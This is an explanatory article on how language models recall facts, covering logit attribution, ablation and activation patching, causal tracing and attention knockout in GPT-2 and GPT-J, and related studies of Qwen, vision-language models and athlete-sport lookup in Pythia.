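# How several pathways in a language model combine to recall one fact

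## How a language model completes a factual sentence, and how its parts are tested

In research on language models, factual recall means completing a sentence with a fact that the sentence does not contain. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model such as Llama 3.1 continues with "Italy". The prompt does not name Italy, so the answer must come from the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers learned during training.

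This small task has been studied extensively in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. It has one right answer, which makes success easy to score. Researchers also hope that finding where a model stores a fact would let them correct or delete it there. Experiments have found several pathways that lead to "Italy" at once, rather than a single place where the fact is stored. A pathway is a route through particular layers by which part of the prompt raises the score of the answer. When an experimenter disables one pathway, the model usually still answers "Italy". This result has more than one possible explanation, and the explanations require different tests.

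Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than ten billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. An experimenter has to read and overwrite each model's internal vectors many thousands of times.

### The prompt and the layers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, write a fact as a triple of a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an attribute (Italy). They also define two wider sets of attributes. The first contains everything true of the subject, including Italy, Rome, ancient and ruins. The second contains everything that could answer the relation for some subject, including Italy, Spain, Albania and Egypt. Of these examples, only Italy is in both sets.

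A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the residual stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

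Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At position i it computes a weight for every token so far, and its output is a weighted sum:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W x_j

Here x_j is the vector the head reads at position j, A_ij is the weight on that position, and W is a matrix that stays fixed after training. The weights determine where the head takes information from, while W determines which information it takes and in what form. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each token position independently of the others. A transformer layer contains one MLP layer and a set of attention heads that work in parallel.

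Attention heads cannot take information from later tokens, a rule known as causal masking. The words "country of" come after "Colosseum", so whatever the early layers load about the Colosseum at its tokens cannot depend on which fact the sentence will need. The model makes its prediction from the vector at the final position, the token "of". Facts about the Colosseum therefore have to travel from the subject tokens to the final position through attention heads, either in one step or by way of the tokens in between.

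### Why the logits are a sum

After the last layer, L, the residual stream at the final position is

z_L = e + (a_1 + … + a_L) + (m_1 + … + m_L)

where e is the embedding of "of", a_1 to a_L are the attention outputs of the successive layers at that position, and m_1 to m_L are the MLP outputs. Each attention output is in turn a sum over heads.

To get a prediction out of z_L, the model first divides it by a normalisation factor S, which grows in proportion to the length of the vector. It then compares the result with one fixed direction for every token in its vocabulary. The closeness of the match is that token's logit, its score before the model turns scores into probabilities:

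logit(v) = (u_v · z_L) / S

with u_v standing for the direction of token v. (Some models also subtract the vector's average and add constants, which complicates the bookkeeping and leaves the argument alone.) A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so

logit(v) = (u_v · e)/S + Σ (u_v · a_l)/S + Σ (u_v · m_l)/S

with both sums running over the layers. Once S has a fixed value, every component makes its own separate addition to the logit of "Italy".

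This calculation is exact for the run being analysed, but it only approximates what would happen if a component were removed, because S depends on z_L and z_L depends on every component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows that removing a head that contributes strongly to the answer usually shortens the vector. This lowers S, so all the remaining contributions grow in proportion, offsetting part of the loss. If S falls by 2% and the remaining contributions to the answer total 15, they grow by about 0.3.

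A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of these powers over the vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the conversion is nonlinear, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already contributed, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). For that reason, they prefer to measure effects in logits, ideally as the difference between two logits.

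### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain" are the only candidate answers, and that the contributions at the final position have three parts. The subject part comes from heads that read the tokens of "Colosseum", the relation part from heads and MLP layers that respond to "country of", and the mixed part from heads that read both. The numbers below are invented.

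| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome | Spain | Italy's probability among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject part alone | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 37.1% |
| Relation part alone | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 42.4% |
| Mixed part alone | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.6% |
| All three | 6.5 | 4 | 2.7 | 90.5% |
| Without the relation part | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 61.5% |
| Without the subject part | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 66.7% |
| Without the mixed part | 5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 77.9% |

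The subject part alone ranks Rome first, which is reasonable because Rome is as closely associated with the Colosseum as Italy is. The relation part alone ranks Spain first because it favours countries but carries no information about the building. Italy is a close second in both. When the two parts are added, Italy is far ahead, with about 90% of the probability among these candidates.

When any one part is removed, Italy remains the top answer, at about 62% without the relation part, 67% without the subject part and 78% without the mixed part. The remaining parts do not change. Italy stays first because its lead was larger than any single part's contribution to it. Changing the answer requires removing the mixed part and one other. The model answers Rome with only the subject part left and Spain with only the relation part left, but it still answers Italy with only the mixed part left.

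Chughtai and colleagues call models that work in roughly this way "additive" and set three conditions for the term. Several components must each independently raise the logit of the right answer. Their outputs must differ in kind, so two copies of the same component do not count. Together, they must reinforce the right answer, even if a component alone would rank another answer first. Real outputs show signs of this addition. In Pythia-2.8b, the model they mainly studied, the three highest-scoring continuations of "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" were Italy, Albania and Rome. Each wrong answer fits part of the prompt, since Albania is a country and the Colosseum is in Rome.

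A model that adds up several contributions can still fail when it loses one. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the additive mechanism with a toy model that decides whether a number is divisible by six. It adds 1 to "true" if the number is divisible by two, adds another 1 if it is divisible by three, and always gives "false" 1.5. For the number 12, "true" wins by 2 to 1.5. Removing either rule lowers "true" to 1 for every multiple of six, so the model gets them all wrong. Whether an answer survives the loss of one contribution depends on its margin over the alternatives, which the additive form alone does not determine.

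The Colosseum numbers also show how the choice of measure can hide a part's contribution. The subject part looks mildly harmful (3 − 3.5 = −0.5) and the relation part essential (+2) when we measure Italy's lead over Rome. If we instead measure Italy's lead over Spain, the subject part contributes +3 and the relation part −0.2. Chughtai and colleagues raise this point against earlier work on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Comparing the logits of "Mary" and "John" isolates how the model chooses between the names, but cancels out whatever made the model predict a name at all.

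### Reading a component's output, and replacing it

Direct logit attribution takes a component's output vector from an ordinary run and computes its term in the sum above, without altering the model. On a real prompt it yields rows like the first three in the table, one for each head and each MLP layer. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, its term can be split further by the token each part came from. Chughtai and colleagues use this split to sort heads into subject, relation and mixed heads.

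Direct attribution misses any effect a component has through other components. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found late attention heads in a Gemma model whose direct attribution was zero. Removing them still shifted the output, because they acted through the MLP layers after them.

Ablation replaces a component's output with something else and lets the run continue. Experimenters choose among three main replacements:

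- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. It is the simplest to carry out, but later layers may never have received anything like it in training.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many prompts, which keeps what the component always contributes and discards what is specific to this prompt. The average may itself be unnatural. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, cites the case of two neurons whose joint values lie on a circle: their mean is the centre, a value they never take.
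- Resample ablation puts in the component's output on some other prompt. This is a vector the component really produces, though the outcome varies a lot with the prompt.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reduce that variation in *The Hydra Effect* by drawing replacements from 15 other prompts and averaging the results. Resampling runs the model many times on natural vectors and averages the outputs, whereas mean ablation runs it once on an averaged vector.

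Activation patching is more selective, because the experimenter chooses a replacement that differs in one respect. In the procedure Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the vector at one chosen place in the model with the stored one. The experimenter measures how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris, then repeats the test for every place of interest. Lincroft and colleagues show that copying the layer-20 vector at "Tower" from an Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt changes the prediction from Rome to Paris.

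The choice of prompts limits which components the experiment can find. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts differ in their subject, so the swap reveals components that carry information about the subject. It doesn't reveal a component that responds only to the relation, because that component has much the same output in both runs. To find it, one has to keep the Colosseum as the subject and change "in the city of" to "in the country of".

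The direction of copying also matters. Copying vectors from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests which ones the answer "Rome" needs, while copying the other way tests which are enough to bring "Rome" back. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither matters. Restoring one of them, however, brings the answer back. If the answer needs both components, corrupting either one breaks it and restoring only one has no effect.

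An experimenter can also confine an intervention to a single connection. For example, they can block only a component's direct path to the logits by changing its contribution to the final sum z_L while every later layer still receives the component's original output. Path patching generalizes this technique to the connection between any two components.

### Direct effect and total effect

McGrath and colleagues borrow two definitions from the theory of causal inference. Let an experimenter replace a component's output c with c′. Then:

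- direct effect = the answer's logit with c′ in place and every other component kept at its original output, minus the original logit;
- total effect = the answer's logit with c′ in place and every later component free to react, minus the original logit.

If S also keeps its original value, the direct effect is (u · c′ − u · c)/S, where u is the direction of the answer token. Under zero ablation, this is the negative of the component's direct logit attribution.

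An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect on a logit, because later heads and MLP layers receive changed inputs and produce changed outputs, which also affect that logit. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter has to restore every later output to its original value or block only the component's direct path to the logit.

A component's total effect can be larger or smaller than its direct effect. An MLP layer working on the last token of "Colosseum" adds nothing to the vector at the final position, so it has no direct effect on the word after "of", but removing it may still ruin the answer. McGrath and colleagues found that even at the final position, the early layers of a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

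The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. When the head is ablated, the logit falls by only 0.2, so changes after the head have made up about 0.3. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measure the network's response as the difference between the actual score and a "no-response baseline", the score expected if the removed contributions vanished and everything else stayed the same. Because the network can respond in this way, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses attributions to rank heads and does not assume that their sum equals the effect of intervening on those heads.

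### Three reasons a fact can survive damage

Suppose an experimenter ablates the relation part in the invented example and the model still answers "Italy". The other contributions may be enough to produce that answer. In that case, Italy's logit falls from 6.5 to 4.5, losing only the 2 that the relation part supplied, and stays above Rome's 4. The direct and total effects are equal because every other component does what it did before.

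Alternatively, later parts may compensate for the damage. Suppose Italy's logit should fall to 4.5 but is 5.6 instead. Repeating direct logit attribution on the damaged run would show where the extra 1.1 came from: later components that add more than before, components that now lower Italy's logit less than they did, or a smaller S. This compensation is called self-repair, and it can keep the answer in first place even when it is incomplete.

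Another possibility is that the model has an alternative path, a different set of layers that produces the same answer when the experimenter bypasses the usual ones. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for such paths in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They passed the subject's vectors through a few chosen layers, and in the layers between them used vectors from a prompt about a different subject. For most facts, they found a second set of layers that could produce the answer. They leave open whether the model ever uses these deeper layers to recall facts in an ordinary run, or whether they are remnants of training. An alternative path in this sense is something the layers can do under intervention, whereas self-repair is a change that researchers observe in later components after an ablation.

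Mueller applies a long-debated example from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, the rocks hit at the same time and either alone would have broken the bottle. Taking away one rock still leaves the bottle broken, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's makes no difference unless Suzy's is missing. Mueller treats attention heads that take over a task only after an ablation as a case of preemption. A search that removes components one at a time from an intact model will miss these heads, because they take over only when the primary component is gone. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

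Additive contributions are easier to detect if the experimenter records the logit, since each one shifts it by a measurable amount. In the invented example, an experimenter who removed the three parts one at a time and checked only whether the model still answered "Italy" would conclude that each part was unnecessary, even though nothing else contributes to the answer.

The three explanations can hold at once for the same fact, which may have margin to spare, some compensation from later heads and an unused alternative path. Comparing direct with total effects shows how much of the survival is due to compensation. Finding an alternative path takes more work, because the experimenter has to disable the usual layers and try other sets, and a model with 32 layers has more than four billion possible sets. Hochman and colleagues use a greedy search, which skips as many layers as it can at each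 step, and they regard the redundancy they found as a lower bound.

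## Blocking attention in GPT-2 and GPT-J: enrichment, relation transfer and extraction

To disable the layers that a model usually relies on for a fact, an experimenter must first find them. Two studies of GPT-2 and GPT-J supplied the standard account of where these layers are. One damaged the prompt and then repaired parts of the computation, while the other cut connections inside the model with the prompt intact.

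### Damaging the subject and restoring one vector

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It takes three runs. In the first, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter stores every internal vector. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is. The third run repeats the noisy one but puts back a single stored vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the rest of the model continue from there. The resulting gain is the indirect effect of that vector:

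indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and one vector restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring vectors at the final position in the last layers recovered much of the lost probability, as expected so close to the prediction. More surprisingly, restoring vectors at the last token of the subject in the middle layers also helped. Restoring just the layer 15 vector at that token recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.5 percentage points lost.

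A residual stream vector contains the output of every layer below it, so this result does not separate the contribution of MLP layers from that of attention. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the two kinds of output separately. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing. When they restored ten adjacent layers at once at the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. They then restored a clean vector at that token while holding the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, but vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. An early vector evidently helps only if the middle MLP layers can process it, and that processing is complete by the higher layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that each of these MLP layers takes in the subject's identity and adds some of the subject's properties,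 and that attention later copies the sum to the final position.

Sometimes an earlier subject token is decisive instead of the last one. For "Windows Media Player", the model's answer about the manufacturer depended on the MLP layers at "Windows".

How sharply the site stands out also depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, exchanging one subject for another instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with exchanged subjects. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, but they do not call the noise results illusory. Restoring layers together also raises the peak. For windows of three, five and ten MLP layers,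 it was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak obtained by summing the layers' separate effects. The importance of the last subject token also varies with the measure. With exchanged subjects, its summed effect was 4.33 times that of the middle subject tokens in probability, but 1.22 times in logit difference.

Causal tracing thus gives good evidence that MLP layers act jointly on the subject's tokens and that this processing is important for recalling the fact. It gives weaker evidence that the fact is stored in a narrow band of layers.

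### Cutting the final position off from earlier tokens

Editing can change a fact even when it alters weights outside the places where tracing locates that fact. Motivated by this puzzle, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how information moves through a model as it recalls a fact. The prompts came from CounterFact, a set of factual statements assembled by Meng and colleagues. Geva and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 queries for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, which has 28 layers and six billion parameters. They counted every token outside the subject as part of the relation.

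Their method, attention knockout, intervenes on the weights with which one position reads another. An attention head computes these from raw scores s:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Setting s_ij to minus infinity makes A_ij zero. Doing this in every head of a layer, with i as the final position and j as each token of "Colosseum", stops attention in that layer from moving information directly from the subject to the final token, "of". Geva and colleagues blocked attention this way in a window of nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, moved the window up through the model, and recorded the proportional change in the answer's probability.

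Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens in lower layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the prompt named the subject before or after the relation.

A 60% fall in the answer's probability lowers its log-odds against all other tokens combined by about 2.8 if the probability starts at 90%, and by about 1.1 if it starts at 27%.

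Geva and colleagues also tested which subject tokens matter by letting the final position attend to only one of them in the blocked layers. The model usually kept its prediction if that token was the last one in the subject. Otherwise, the prediction typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability. Causal tracing, a different method, had also pointed to the last subject token.

Some of the 60% effect is unrelated to the subject. The attention weights in a head add up to one, so blocking some tokens raises the weights on the rest. Language models often place a large share of attention on the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, and in many CounterFact prompts that token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest effect of blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%, and the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J fell from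 about 20% to under 5%. The two effects still peaked at different layers.

Information can also get past the block if a layer below the window has already moved it to the final position, or to a token in between, such as "country", that the final position can still attend to. Windows of several layers reduce this problem but locate the transfer less precisely. With a window of one layer, blocking the relation in GPT-2 made no significant difference, which suggests that the transfer takes place over several layers.

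Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, ran the same test on Llama 3 and Mistral models and adapted it to Mamba, an architecture that carries earlier tokens forward in a running state. In all of these models, cutting the final position off from the subject in the later middle layers lowered the answer's probability. The models differed more in when they used the relation tokens. GPT-2 depended on them in early layers and the Mamba models in late ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) blocked nothing and instead measured the subject's contribution in LLaMA-3-8B by the length of the vector that attention brings from the subject tokens to the last token. This contribution was large in the middle layers for both true answers and false answers that rest on associations with the subject, so a strong flow from the subject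 is a sign of recall but doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

### What the subject's vector contains

Geva and colleagues next examined what information attention could read from the subject. After each layer, they compared the vector at the last subject token with the vocabulary directions that the model normally applies only after its last layer. In GPT-2, the vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40 scored high for "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The vector for "Roman Republic" scored high for "Rome", "Augustus" and "Caesar".

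To turn such lists into a number, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and removed common words and word fragments, which left about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2. The attributes rate is the share of the vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens that are among these candidates. Random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would score roughly 2%. The average of a subject's token embeddings scored 4.1%, and by the upper layers the vector at the last subject token reached almost 50%.

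They then set the outputs of ten consecutive layers at that token to zero and measured the rate again at layer 40. Zeroing early MLP layers lowered the rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. Early MLP layers therefore do most of the subject enrichment, which is the loading of many attributes into this vector.

The attributes rate is a crude measure because it counts any word that occurs in the retrieved text, whether or not the word is true of the subject. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The projection is a more serious weakness because it applies the final layer's directions to vectors that still have many layers to pass through. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is least accurate early in the model.

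*MicroLens* (2026) shows how much the plain projection can miss. When Gemma-3-4B completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the projection at the token "Dallas" ranked the state among its top five words only from layer 22, while a different method, the J-lens, did so from about layer 7. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at that token made the model answer "Sacramento", so the early content also affected the output. A slow rise in the attributes rate may therefore partly reflect attributes that the model loaded earlier changing into a form the projection can read.

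### Where the answer comes out

The enriched vector holds many attributes, but only one answers the prompt. Geva and colleagues define an extraction event as one where a layer's output at the final position gives the highest score to the token that the whole model predicts. In the sum for the logits, the layer's own addition must be larger for "Italy" than for any other token.

| Connections blocked from the final position | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
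|---|---|---|
| Attention layers, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention layers, subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention layers, all other tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention layers, only the last subject token and the final position visible | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLP layers, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41% |

Each figure is the share of queries with an extraction event in at least one layer. Attention is the more common extractor in both models, and it extracts in the same layers where blocking attention to the subject does the most damage. It also does more than copy the top entry from the subject's vector, since at extraction events the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector and first in the attention output.

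In Geva and colleagues' account, early MLP layers enrich the last subject token, and information about the relation passes to the final position. Attention at the final position then uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject.

The extraction rate counts only the token that is promoted most, so it misses a correct answer that ranks second or lower. In the invented Colosseum example, the mixed part would count as an extraction because it promotes Italy most. The subject part would not, because it promotes Rome most, even though it gives Italy twice as many points as the mixed part does. The rate can also count an extraction in a layer that didn't use the subject. For example, a head that promotes "Spain" after every "country of" would register an extraction whenever the right answer is Spain.

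Geva and colleagues also looked for facts in the attention heads' own weights. For a head with matrix W, they calculated how much it would raise each vocabulary token v if it read the bare embedding of a subject token t:

score(t → v) = u_v · W e_t

They then checked whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for any token of the subject. Some head passed this test in 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's. For example, one head in GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple", the answer to a question about the iPod Classic. The mappings in GPT-2 were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. Seven heads each extracted the answer in at least 10% of queries, and the strongest mappings in their weights covered hundreds of facts, such as Chicago with Illinois. The test is approximate because a head in a real run reads an enriched vector instead of an embedding,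 so a head may extract the fact without passing the test, or pass it but produce its output from something else in the vector.

This account applies to facts that the model learned in training. When the prompt supplies the fact, the model may retrieve it differently. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) found this in Qwen2.5-1.5B on seven items, such as the name of the user's dog. Blocking attention from the answer position to the place where the prompt stated the name removed 59% of the benefit of stating it, while blocking attention to "dog" removed none.

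### More than one route in the same figures

These results do not fit a single chain from enrichment to extraction, although they are often presented that way. In GPT-2, an average of 2.15 attention layers per query rank the answer first, so the answer is usually extracted more than once. MLP layers also extract the answer, and in 10.2% of the queries where at least one did, no attention layer extracted it.

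The sample contained only queries that the model answered correctly. Even so, attention had no extraction event in 31.8% of GPT-2's queries, and the MLP layers had one in only some of those. In more than a fifth of the queries, no attention or MLP layer ranked the answer first. The outputs of several layers that each ranked something else first must have added up to the right answer, as the subject and relation parts do in the invented example.

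The model can also extract some attributes without much enrichment. Geva and colleagues fed the higher attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before the MLP layers had done much processing, and the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Some of the remaining extractions may come from the heads whose weights link "iPod" directly to "Apple", since such a head needs little more than the name.

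Attention knockout measures total effects, so it cannot show whether the probability left after a block comes from other contributions, self-repair, or subject information that had already moved elsewhere.

### When the subject comes from an image

Vision-language models provide a natural test of enrichment. Many of them attach an image encoder to an existing language model, which then answers questions about the image. If the language model recognises the pictured object only in its middle layers, its early MLP layers cannot have added facts about that object.

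In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared 14 such models, where possible, with the text-only model inside them. They showed each model a picture and asked, for instance, who invented the object in it. They discarded cases in which the model could not name the object, so that failures of recognition would not count as failures of recall. Recall from images was worse than recall from text in 11 of the 14 models. The losses ranged from about 4 points in GPT-4o (77% to 73%) to 18 points in LLaVA-MORE-8B (41% to 23%).

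In three LLaVA models with large losses, simple classifiers could not identify the pictured object from the internal vectors until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or nothing, the classifiers succeeded at every layer. A gradient-based estimate of each layer's importance showed activity at the early subject site in the text-only models and in Gemma and Qwen, but not in the LLaVA models.

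For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues then took 100 questions that the model got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. They copied the missing early MLP outputs from the text run, where they were computed at the object's name, into the image run at the position where a gradient estimate predicted the most benefit. This recovered 35% of the answers on average. Placing the same outputs at random positions recovered 16%, and feeding the image model's own later vectors back into its earlier layers recovered 13%.

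The copied outputs carry facts about the object, so the test shows that the later layers of a LLaVA model can still use such facts when they receive them. The test accounts for about a third of the failures, or less after subtracting the effect of random placement. Fine-tuning had also changed the language models inside the LLaVA systems, so full recovery was unlikely. Asking the models to describe the object before answering gives the early layers a name to process. This almost closed the gap for Pixtral-Large-124B (71% against 72%) but did not narrow it for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

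LLaVA-MORE-8B still got more than half as many questions right as its text-only counterpart, apparently without the usual early enrichment. This bears on redundancy, because either the model's later layers can look up some facts themselves, or training on images gave it another way to retrieve them.

### Early attention in Qwen and DeepSeek

GPT-2 and GPT-J are old and closely related, yet Meng and colleagues noticed that early attention at the subject mattered more in GPT-J. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They repeated causal tracing at the last subject token with 100 facts that each model could recall. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen,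 restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

A second experiment suggests a different conclusion. They restored the clean vector at the subject but held either the attention output or the MLP output at its noisy value, in the layers where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table gives the share of the restoration effect that disappeared.

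| Model | Attention held at noisy value | MLP held at noisy value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen relies on its MLP layers as heavily as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues discount the test on the grounds that information can get around a blocked attention layer by other paths. They put more trust in a third experiment, in which they zeroed the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token and measured how many of the model's top 50 output tokens still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention markedly reduced that number in most Qwen models.

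The three results are compatible if attention and MLP layers work in sequence. Early attention could write something into the subject's vector that the MLP layers need for their lookup. Removing that attention output would then disrupt the lookup, and restoring it would help, even if the attention weights stored no facts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found this kind of dependence in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the first layer's attention output recovered 0.238 on its measure of the causal effect, restoring the next eight MLP layers recovered 0.781, and restoring both recovered 0.943. The same study found a second, later peak when it restored ten layers at a time. Testing layers one at a time showed many small contributions instead of that peak, which supports Zhang and Nanda's warning about windows.

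Early attention may write the rest of the name into its last token, since the last token of "Colosseum" means little without the tokens before it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because early attention still mattered more in Qwen than in the GPT models when Choe and colleagues tested 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens.

Models in the same family can also differ. LLaMA-3.2-3B lost more when its early attention was zeroed, unlike the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared the width of the MLP layers, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary size, but none of these distinguished the models that depend on early attention from those that do not.

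## Athletes and their sports: what the early MLP layers look up

Zeroing the early MLP layers of GPT-2 prevents most subject enrichment, but it does not show how those layers get from a name to facts about the person. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this at the level of single neurons in *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They studied one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. Many people share a first name or a surname, so a model usually has to combine the two, as with Michael Jordan, before it can recall the person's sport.

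They studied Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model and the smallest they found that could name the sport of many athletes. Each prompt began with a worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an incomplete sentence about another athlete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They suspect that the example only raises the logits of all sports. From several thousand athletes, they kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. Selecting athletes the model gets right lets in some lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random among the three sports for a thousand unfamiliar athletes, it would be right about 333 times. The 50% threshold reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

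### From 32 layers to five

The Google DeepMind team worked backwards from the answer. At the final position, they replaced each component's output with its output for an athlete in another sport, changing only its direct path to the logits. Few components had much effect. Head 20 in layer 16 (counting layers from 0) had the largest, and it mostly attends to the last token of the athlete's name. The five heads with the next largest effects got much of their signal from this head's output at the name.

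The team used this head's weights to calculate how strongly it would promote "baseball", "basketball" and "football" for any input vector at the name, much as Geva and colleagues had done for bare embeddings. The team replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards with these three scores, then simplified the earlier layers step by step.

| What remains of the model | Athletes classified correctly |
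|---|---|
| Full model, on the filtered athletes | 100% |
| Three scores in place of everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Scores read after layer 6 instead | about 90% |
| Also without the text before the name, and without attention from layer 2 on | 85% |
| Also without MLP layer 1 | 81% |

Removing attention layer 0 or 1, by contrast, ruined the lookup, because these layers bring the earlier name tokens to the last one. For names of exactly two tokens, the team could replace the start of the model with a sum:

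x = E_first(Michael) + E_last(Jordan) + constant

E_first and E_last are fixed tables with one vector per token. The tables differ, so "Duncan" has one vector as a first name and another as a surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 transform the sum of the first-name and surname vectors, and the three scores computed from the result indicate the sport. On a filtered set of two-token names, these five MLP layers gave the right sport for 86% of athletes. They are Pythia's own layers, with no separate training for the task and most of the surrounding model removed.

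The circuit therefore has three steps. Early attention combines the name tokens at the last name token, MLP layers 2 to 6 convert the result into a direction for the sport, and later attention heads move that direction to the final position. The bare name was nearly enough, so the lookup needs neither the worked example nor any other hint that the answer should be a sport. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's venue for interpretability research, also found sport information early. By layer 9, features that respond to baseball and tennis texts were active on the names Babe Ruth and Serena Williams.

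Five MLP layers do most of the lookup, but later ones also help. Keeping the MLP layers up to layer 15 raised accuracy from 85% to 94%. The team suspects that these later layers strengthen a signal that is already present.

### Can one step combine the two names?

An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each computes one number from the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to that number:

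output = f(w_in · x + b) w_out

The function f sets most negative values to roughly zero, which lets a neuron test for a combination. If is_Michael and is_Jordan are each 1 or 0, then f(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) is 1 only when both names are present.

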